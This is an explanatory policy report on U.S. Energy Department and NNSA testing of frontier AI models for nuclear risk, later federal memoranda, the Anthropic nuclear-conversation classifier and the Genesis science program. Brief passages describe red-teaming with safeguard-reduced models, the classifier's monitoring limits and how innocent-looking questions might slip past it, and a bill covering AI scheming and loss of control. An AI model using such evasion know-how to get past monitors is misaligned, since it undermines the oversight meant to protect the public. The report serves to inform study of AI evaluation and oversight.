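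DOE and Commerce had agreed on much of this before Biden signed NSM-25. Their officials signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) between July 22 and August 22, 2024. It gave DOE the lead on both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. For chemical and biological threats, Commerce would lead the unclassified evaluations, while DOE would perform both classified and unclassified tests. NSM-25 made the nuclear part of the agreement a presidential instruction and added the deadlines and the annual assessment.

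Commerce also agreed to lead negotiations on behalf of both departments for access to AI companies' models. In return, DOE would do its best to meet Commerce's requests for time on its supercomputers, and would give staff with the necessary clearances access to classified cloud systems. Soon afterward, in August 2024, AISI signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. But NNSA had started testing Claude four months earlier, so it had not needed AISI's help to get access.

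The agreement between DOE and Commerce is more explicit than NSM-25 about the laboratories. Laboratory staff would participate at the direction of DOE or NNSA, consistent with the laboratories' management and operating contracts. The coordinators were Fu for DOE and Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, for Commerce.

The agreement was written to outlast the Biden administration. Its five-year term runs until August 2029, after the presidential term that began in January 2025 ends. But it is not legally binding and provides no money, so each department pays its own costs. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice. The agreement could survive a change of president if the new officials found it useful or left it alone, but it did not protect the laboratories from officials who wanted to end the work.

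The Departments of Energy and Commerce announced their agreement on October 30, six days after Biden signed NSM-25. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks as a main focus. The departments had the most left to work out in those areas, since DOE already had a nuclear testing program and clear responsibility for it.

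### The TRAINS Taskforce

AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. The taskforce, a group of government experts that AISI would chair, brought more of the laboratories into the work. Its members would develop new ways to test models, assess national security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

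DOE and ten of its 17 laboratories joined the taskforce. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the three weapons laboratories, five from the Office of Science (Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest), and the Idaho and Savannah River laboratories. The other founding members came from the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

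The taskforce gave the laboratories a formal role in testing AI models for more than nuclear risk, but joining it did not require many staff. According to PNNL (2024), Pacific Northwest named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who led the laboratory's work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before companies deployed them and to determine "what risks, if any," they might pose to the public.

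The Biden administration presented TRAINS as a way to carry out NSM-25, but the memorandum's testing instructions do not mention a taskforce. AISI could therefore keep the group going without NSM-25, as long as the agencies still wanted to send people. The announcement did not mention a budget for the taskforce.

### Deadlines after Biden left office

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the election and 88 days before the end of his term. The shortest deadline for DOE's testing was 120 days, so his officials could begin the work but would leave office before any of it was due.

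| Time allowed | Date due | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | Seek to develop the capability to test models for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | Use it to complete initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a frontier model |
| 210 days | May 22, 2025 | Develop a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations with Homeland Security and AISI |
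| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | Send the president the first annual assessment and start the chemical and biological pilot project |

NNSA may have met much of the first deadline early. In its review of 2024, NNSA wrote that it had "developed a capability to evaluate radiological and nuclear risks" from frontier models. It released the review on December 19, 2024, two months before the deadline and a month before Trump took office. But the two-sentence entry doesn't say whether NNSA had the automated tests and transfer arrangements that Biden had asked for, or whether it could finish an evaluation in 30 days.

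The later deadlines depended more on the new administration. Trump's appointees would have to decide whether to complete the chemical and biological roadmap, and the first annual assessment would go to Trump. When Axios reported on the Claude pilot in November 2024, it noted that nobody knew whether such partnerships would survive the transition. Elon Musk, who was then close to the president-elect, had supported a California bill to tighten safety controls on large models, but he was also promoting his own company's less restricted AI.

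## What happened to laboratory testing of AI models after January 2025?

DOE kept testing AI models for nuclear risk for at least the first year of Trump's second term. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that NNSA was evaluating its Claude models, and by then the two had also built a filter to detect suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons. NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that assigned the work to DOE, stayed in force until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear-risk testing. NNSA may still be doing the work, but it no longer has a public presidential instruction to do so.

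### The mandate until June 2026

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI. The revocation ended DOE's instruction to build evaluation tools and testbeds, although the deadline for that work had passed six months earlier. It also ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government, which then had to rely more on what companies chose to share.

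NSM-25 was a separate document, so it survived. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models. The order itself was milder. In it, Trump told White House advisers to review actions taken under Executive Order 14110, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. NSM-25 was open to review because Biden had written it in response to Executive Order 14110, which called for such a memorandum, but it remained formally in force for about sixteen more months.

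It is hard to tell how closely DOE followed NSM-25 during those months. All four testing deadlines had passed by July 2025, but DOE did not have to publish the results, so outsiders don't know whether Trump received the first annual assessment.

DOE still claimed the role in public. The department's web page *AI* states that DOE "leads, via NNSA," the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. The page displays a date of June 3, 2025, more than four months into Trump's term. This is only modest evidence that the new administration supported the role, because officials may have written the text earlier and left it up.

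### What NSPM-11 changed for DOE

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance." The main reasons given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) are that NSM-25 burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither reason is about testing models for nuclear risk.

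DOE still has several jobs under NSPM-11, but they are different ones:

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Public text of NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological risk | DOE tests frontier models, mainly through NNSA, and completes initial evaluations within 30 days | No provision |
| Annual assessment | DOE reports its findings to the president every year | No provision |
| Chemical and biological risk | DOE helps plan classified tests and starts a pilot project | No provision |
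| Computing | DOE considers large-scale AI when it plans new facilities | DOE helps develop a roadmap for computing access by September 3, 2026, which should include high-security facilities and an AI test range |
| AI companies | DOE makes arrangements to receive their models securely for testing | DOE develops partnerships by October 3, 2026, to help protect their technology, which may include joint red-teaming |

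Trump also told DOE to help the national security agencies start exchanging data and AI models, and to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission. DOE has a supporting role in writing a strategy for managing AI risks within those agencies.

The joint red-teaming comes closest to NNSA's earlier work, but its purpose is to help companies secure their most advanced technology. DOE, the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) are supposed to provide that help. One threat is a "distillation attack," in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Government experts could also use a joint exercise to ask about nuclear weapons, but Trump did not require them to.

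NSPM-11 gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing the AI that national security agencies use. DOE has no part in that assignment. These tests are meant to show whether a system is secure and reliable for soldiers and intelligence officers, whereas NNSA's tests under NSM-25 were meant to show whether someone could misuse a model to build a weapon. A model that answered every question about bomb design correctly might be very useful to a cleared weapons designer but very dangerous if the public could use it.

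In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda. His evidence is mostly about keeping commanders accountable for military AI, on which the two texts are similar. But DOE's central testing assignment has disappeared from the public text.

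The civilian standards body's voluntary testing program continued under Trump and gained three more companies a month before he signed NSPM-11. NNSA, a national security agency, was already testing Claude on a classified system in 2024, under Biden. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Biden sent frontier models to the civilian body for voluntary testing, while Trump is bringing testing "in-house." This describes the new rules for buying AI fairly well, but it omits NNSA's earlier testing and the continued civilian program.

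### Does NNSA still have the lead?

Trump may have secretly kept NNSA's role. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex by September 3, 2026. Its contents are unknown, but nuclear-risk testing would be a natural subject. However, NSM-25 also had a classified annex, and Biden still put the nuclear assignment in the public text, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why Trump left it out.

NNSA also doesn't need a presidential memorandum to test models. It began testing them before NSM-25, and NSPM-11 has a standard clause preserving agencies' existing legal authority. The practical losses are the 30-day standard, the annual report to the president and the clear statement to other agencies that testing models for nuclear risks is DOE's job.

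That statement remains in one other document, the five-year agreement that DOE and the Commerce Department signed in 2024. The agreement predates NSM-25, so it probably does not count as guidance "associated" with the memorandum. If neither department has withdrawn, the agreement is the clearest public basis for NNSA's lead, though a weak one because it is not legally binding.

### Continued tests of Claude

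NNSA's pilot with Anthropic was due to end in February 2025, but the testing continued. That August, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes a formal partnership dating from February 2024, two months before the red-teaming began.

According to the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic does not run its own evaluations for nuclear and radiological risk, so it depends on NNSA for them. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance." Anthropic uses the results to design safeguards but does not publish them.

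The same report has much more on biology, including the model's score of 48.3 percent on a difficult virology test, compared with an average of 22.1 percent for human experts. Its single paragraph on nuclear risk doesn't specify whether NNSA tested Opus 4.6 itself, what the testers tried or how the model did. The paragraph is good evidence that the partnership had survived a change of president, but it doesn't show that NNSA was meeting the 30-day standard in NSM-25 or testing every new Claude model.

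### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and DOE's laboratories to develop a classifier, an AI system that sorts material into categories. The classifier labels nuclear-related conversations with Claude as either concerning or benign. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it is supposed to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

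Anthropic and NNSA began developing safeguards after a year of red-teaming, which puts the start of this work in about the spring of 2025, under Trump. They had to build the classifier without showing each other everything they knew. NNSA could not give the company classified information, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. They worked around the problem in several steps:

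1. NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, which distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

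FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the preliminary test used more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly, which is the source of the "96 percent accuracy" in Anthropic's announcement.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms. All three can be true only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 benign prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of benign conversations would still have almost a 9 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

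Even a small false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. If users had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, a classifier with the same detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flag 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic soon found that real conversations were harder to sort than the artificial ones. It was testing the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and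 a real spy might ask a series of innocent-looking questions. Anthropic also can't calculate a detection rate for real traffic without knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf is right that a filter can't show that a model knows anything dangerous, but a model might still help by collecting and explaining scattered public information or by correcting a user's mistakes. NNSA's red-teaming is the best available way to find out how much this matters, but its findings are secret, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

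NNSA was examining Anthropic's models in 2024, and by August 2025 the classifier had extended the agency's role to include helping the company monitor the models in use. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA.

### Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products

The partnership ran into trouble in late February 2026 over a dispute unrelated to nuclear testing. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson confirming that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic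 technology."

DOE could have treated the testing of Claude as a separate matter, since an agency that tests a model for dangerous knowledge isn't relying on it as a military planner would. The public evidence doesn't show whether DOE did. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 came out in February, about three weeks before the order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April, and its table of contents lists chemical and biological tests but no section on nuclear risk. That may only reflect a change in format, since Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy in February and reorganized its reports around it. The Mythos report also mentions unnamed "government organizations" among the outside groups that tested the model for various dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

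Some signs suggest that testing could continue despite the dispute. In May 2026 a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that Anthropic's separate testing partnership with the Commerce Department was "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The next month, in NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated the new policies, but allowed waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." By September, according to Klare, many agencies were still using Claude in some capacity and the dispute was in federal court.

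The episode exposed a weakness in NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risk itself, so if NNSA stopped testing them, the company would have no regular source of evidence about that risk. The laboratories would still have their expertise but not access to the model.

### From AISI to CAISI

AISI also kept working after the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Axios reported that the institute went through major changes early in Trump's term, and that people expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. It still continued to test models, and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the spring of 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

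On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers find out what a model can do, since an ordinary version might refuse questions it is able to answer.

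CAISI had also renegotiated the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed under Biden in 2024 so that they reflected the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Klare presents that plan as hands-off, and it did call for removing regulatory barriers, but the administration evidently didn't count voluntary testing among them.

The laboratories are connected to this work through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that DOE and ten of its laboratories joined in November 2024. NIST describes the taskforce as active in May 2026. It says that experts from across the government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST's announcement does not list the members, so it is unclear whether all ten laboratories still participate or how much of the testing their staff do.

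The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This could give the laboratories more to do, because AISI's main job had been unclassified testing, while DOE already had classified systems. But the agreements don't promise the laboratories a larger role, and CAISI could also arrange classified tests with the NSA or another agency.

Most of the public evidence about NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risk comes from Anthropic, and it is unclear how closely the agency has examined models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The CAISI agreements may give NNSA a way to test models from the other leading American developers, though the announcement doesn't mention nuclear risk.

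### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which expanded the government's role in testing models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

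Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to select those partners, so that organizations such as the operators of hospitals, banks or utilities can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Trump expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

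Trump's order does not name DOE or the laboratories, and it gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role in the testing. The departments must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate," so they could ask the laboratories for help, and several laboratories already had a formal connection to cyber testing through TRAINS. The order does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological risks.

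Klare sees the two June directives as a turn toward caution after the administration had largely left AI companies alone. The change had a limited effect on the laboratories. The administration had become more interested in testing AI models, but it gave the leading roles to the NSA and other security agencies.

### A bill to put model testing in DOE

Some members of Congress wanted DOE to do far more. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require DOE to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment and would require developers to participate.

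It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations. DOE could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers would have to hand over materials on request, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (its learned parameters). Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

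DOE would offer classified testing, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The testing would extend well beyond NNSA's specialty to cover weapons use by foreign adversaries and terrorists, threats to infrastructure, "scheming" by AI systems that deceive their operators, loss of human control, and serious damage to civil liberties and the labor market. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

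S. 2938 is stricter than either president's approach, since testing under both Biden and Trump has been voluntary. But it would not give DOE the power to reject a model. A developer that took part and supplied the requested materials could release a system that did badly in the tests. The bill does not mention NNSA or the laboratories or authorize any money, so DOE would have to decide who did the work and find the funds. Evaluating economic harm would also require experts whom weapons laboratories do not usually employ.

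The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, which does not oversee the laboratories. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists one cosponsor, a Democrat. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed the September 2025 referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

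## What is the Genesis Mission, and what has it done so far?

The Genesis Mission is a DOE-led program to speed up scientific research with AI. Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, about six months before dropping the public instruction for DOE to test AI models for nuclear risk. By October 2026, DOE had selected 297 research projects, and its laboratories lead about three in ten of them. DOE has also shown an early version of the shared computing platform at the center of the program, and it probably met the loosely worded August 2026 deadline for it. There is little public evidence so far that the mission has made American science more productive.

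### Who leads it

Trump divided leadership of the Genesis Mission between DOE and the White House. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other participating agencies.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright could also choose a political appointee to run the program day to day. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's home page, names Darío Gil as director. Gil is DOE's under secretary for science and a former senior vice president of IBM Research. Early in the program, FedScoop reported that Gil was meeting with the directors of all 17 laboratories every week.

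The Institute for Law & AI points out that the order can assign responsibilities but can't supply new money or legal authority, so the full plan depends on Congress, other agencies and companies. Other presidential instructions have the same weakness.

### The platform and its closed loop

Trump told DOE to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for the whole mission. It is supposed to have six parts:

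- Computers for training models and running simulations, including the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems.
- AI agents and other software that can explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work.
- Programs that predict how something will behave, simulate it or improve its design.
- Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
- Secure access to data from the government, companies and open sources, plus artificial data that DOE's computers generate.
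- Equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run.

Since companies and universities would share this system with weapons laboratories, DOE also has to vet users, protect classified information and trade secrets, and decide who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the platform as "closed-loop," a term that does not appear in the order. As in the "self-driving" laboratory from the 2019 town halls, a model proposes an experiment, robots run it, and the result goes into the model's training data before the next proposal. Failed experiments are useful too, because they provide training data on what to avoid. The method suits quick, cheap experiments, such as mixing small batches of chemicals, but is harder to apply to something like a nuclear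 reactor, which takes years to build.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is using the method to look for better ways to purify rare earth elements, metals that are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. In a Department of Energy newsletter from about the end of August 2026, Gil wrote that the usual process takes more than 500 chemical steps and uses toxic, expensive ingredients at high temperatures. Brookhaven's scientists want to replace most of those steps with biological molecules that capture the desired metal. In a closed loop, a model would suggest a molecule, an automated laboratory would make it and measure how well it captured the metal, and the model would use the result to suggest a better one.

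AI has helped the Brookhaven team find two molecules that capture the rare earth element terbium. Gil thinks the approach could cut the process to fewer than five steps, but it hasn't done so yet. A useful molecule also has to release the metal, survive repeated use and be cheap to make in bulk. Gil doesn't say how much of the loop has run without people.

Other laboratories are adding similar equipment. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Wright visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025 to announce an "autonomous-capable" system for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen.

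### The deadlines

The order set a quick schedule for a program with no money of its own:

| Time allowed | Date due | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other sources securely |
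| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the platform for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Most of these tasks were internal reviews and plans that DOE did not have to publish. In a February 2026 interview, Gil said the teams were on track to meet the coming deadlines and would show a "minimum viable product," a basic working version of the platform, that year (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026).

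### Did DOE meet the August 2026 deadline?

DOE probably met the literal terms of the 270-day requirement, because Trump asked it only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if it had the money. It is harder to tell whether the platform could do useful work on one of the challenges by August 21.

The main evidence of the Genesis Mission's progress is a demonstration on July 22, 2026, at a DOE conference in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), it came after several delays and consisted of a pre-recorded video, which slightly disappointed some people in the audience. The video showed a gateway through which researchers could choose a leading AI model and start using it without going through government purchasing. The platform would also offer laboratory datasets, AI agents that run simulations, and a way for users to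 connect their own tools.

Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." Much of the work before then had gone into creating a single login for every partner institution. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge called this an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, which makes sense because many different contractors run the laboratories.

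Johney Green, director of the Savannah River laboratory, looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges." In September, DOE still wrote on the mission's home page that it "is building" the platform. Gil's newsletter, published about ten days after the deadline, covers the mission's recent achievements but does not mention an initial operating capability. DOE does not appear to have announced one.

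The other candidate is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that NNSA in June called the platform's first tangible demonstration. But NNSA's account describes its own supercomputers and manufacturing equipment, not the shared system in the July video. The evidence suggests that parts of the platform worked by August, but it doesn't show that a research team had used the whole system to make progress on one of the national challenges.

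### From the first awards to the 26 challenges

DOE announced its first Genesis awards, totaling $320 million, on December 10, 2025, just over two weeks after Trump signed the order. The money was largely for projects at the national laboratories. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which aims to build self-improving models for several fields of science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a system for distributing models and data to researchers. DOE could move this fast partly because it had opened some of the competitions in 2024, under Biden.

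The American Science Cloud has since become central to the program. *Genesis Mission*, a web page from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes it as the foundation of the Genesis platform. Researchers can use it to prepare data, train models and control scientific instruments remotely.

On December 18, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations interested in working on the mission (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). It later created a consortium for companies, universities and other partners. By July 2026, members had promised more than $800 million in support (Department of Energy, 2026).

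In February 2026 DOE published 26 national challenges, which its own offices had chosen. Each comes with a proposed way to use AI on it, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The order had asked for at least 20 challenges in advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. The laboratories already worked in all six fields, so the list gave them new priorities without requiring many of them to change subjects.

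### The 297 projects

In March 2026 DOE invited research teams to apply for $293 million to work on the challenges. It offered Phase I awards to small teams to test promising approaches, and Phase II awards to larger teams for longer projects. DOE received thousands of applications, more than for any previous funding opportunity.

DOE announced 278 selected projects on July 22, the day of the platform demonstration. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The laboratories lead 31 percent of the projects, about half the universities' share.

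Most of these projects are small. FedScoop put the total at $250 million, of which $60 million was for one three-year project to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The other 277 would then get less than $700,000 each on average. DOE warned that it had selected the teams only for negotiations and could still cancel any award.

On October 8, the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, along with six more Phase I projects. The announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence," the administration's new term for all AI. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer replica of its experimental fusion machine to test ways of running the machine. Berkeley will develop software that several laboratories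 can use to design particle accelerators and run them automatically. Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, will use AI to design microchips for places with extreme cold or high radiation.

*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship program. Trump's order had called for fellowships that place young researchers in the laboratories.

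DOE reports a total of 297 projects for the first year, but its counts of 278, 12 and 6 add up to 296. Either DOE added one more project between July and October, or one of its counts is off by one. The total does not seem to include the December 2025 awards, which came from earlier competitions.

The $250 million from July and the $159 million from October come to $409 million, well above the $293 million that DOE offered in March. DOE may have found more money after seeing the applications, or the two totals may count future years differently.

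The October awards barely changed the share of projects led by the laboratories. Laboratories lead at least two of the 12 Phase II projects, while universities and Commonwealth Fusion Systems lead at least seven. Whoever leads the other three, the laboratories lead between 30 and 33 percent of all 297 projects.

The mission depends on the laboratories more than that figure suggests. Sixteen of the 17 are taking part in the projects DOE selected in July, including many that universities lead, and the laboratories supply much of the computing the teams will use. They also received most of the December 2025 money. But Genesis extends beyond the laboratories. Companies make up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July projects, although they lead only 19 of the projects.

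### NNSA's part

NNSA joined the mission on December 1, 2025, a week after the order, by asking AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for ideas about using AI in national security. It asked about building and running AI on classified systems, preparing data for training, improving models, and forming partnerships (NNSA, 2025). Replies were due by January 23, 2026.

NNSA wanted to develop nuclear weapons faster and improve its work to prevent their spread. It also hoped to build "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. Under Genesis, NNSA uses and develops AI, which is very different from its testing of Anthropic's models.

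The best-known result is Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) describes it as a "proof-of-concept flight test vehicle" that its staff designed with AI and supercomputers and partly 3D-printed. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked on it with NNSA's manufacturing site in Kansas City. In two successful flight tests in May 2026, they dropped it from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. NNSA announced the project on June 24. Nearly three weeks earlier, Trump had issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, in which he told DOE to develop AI for national security through Genesis, but the project was already under way by then.

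NNSA says it developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than it could have with traditional manufacturing. The flights are good evidence that the three laboratories and the factory could produce a working vehicle together. The comparison is hard to assess, though, because NNSA did not publish the cost, the development time or the older project it used as a baseline. NNSA also can't attribute the whole improvement to AI, because 3D printing can save a lot of time and money by itself. An experimental vehicle doesn't have to pass all the tests that a nuclear weapon part would, so the savings on a real weapon might be much smaller.

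Venado and El Capitan, the supercomputers used in designing Aires Tide, were already running before Trump signed the Genesis order. Aires Tide is therefore stronger evidence of what NNSA's laboratories could do with AI than of what the Genesis Mission added in its first six months.

### Can the mission double scientific productivity?

DOE's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This goal isn't in Trump's order, where the aim is only to "dramatically accelerate" discovery. By June 2026, Gil was applying the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine," according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

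Productivity would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year to double in ten years. The laboratories could not achieve that alone. The 16 that are FFRDCs did about $21 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, or roughly 2 percent of the trillion-dollar national total. Even if Genesis doubled their output, the national total would rise by only about 2 percent unless their methods spread to universities and companies, which is one reason the platform's outside users matter so much.

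In December 2025 Gil gave the House Science Committee four measures of the mission's success, according to Zhang: the amount of computing available for AI, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. FedScoop reported around the same time that DOE was still working out its measures. In June 2026 Gil added the creation of leading AI models designed for science and their benefits for national security and the economy.

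The early results on these measures are mixed:

- **Computing:** The Department of Energy (2026) set out a timeline in March that included Lux, Equinox and Solstice, three machines it is developing with companies such as AMD and Nvidia.
- **Data:** In November 2026 Gil said that DOE still needed a "huge amount of effort" to get its datasets ready for AI. A year earlier he had called data "the heart of the equation."
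- **Models:** In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science. Its first model, Genesis-Science-1, was then still in development with an outside partner, Arcee.
- **Adoption:** The consortium grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November, and hundreds of teams are due to get access to the platform. These numbers show interest, but not how often scientists use the platform or whether it helps them.

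DOE could do well on all four without doubling productivity. Computers and data are inputs to research, and scientists might use a tool every day without discovering more. To test the goal, DOE would need a measure of scientific output per dollar or per researcher, and a baseline from before the mission began. Such a measure is hard to design because counting papers or patents gives minor and major results equal weight. The annual report to the president must cover measurable advances, publications and prototypes, which relate more closely to the goal, but DOE does not have to make the report public.

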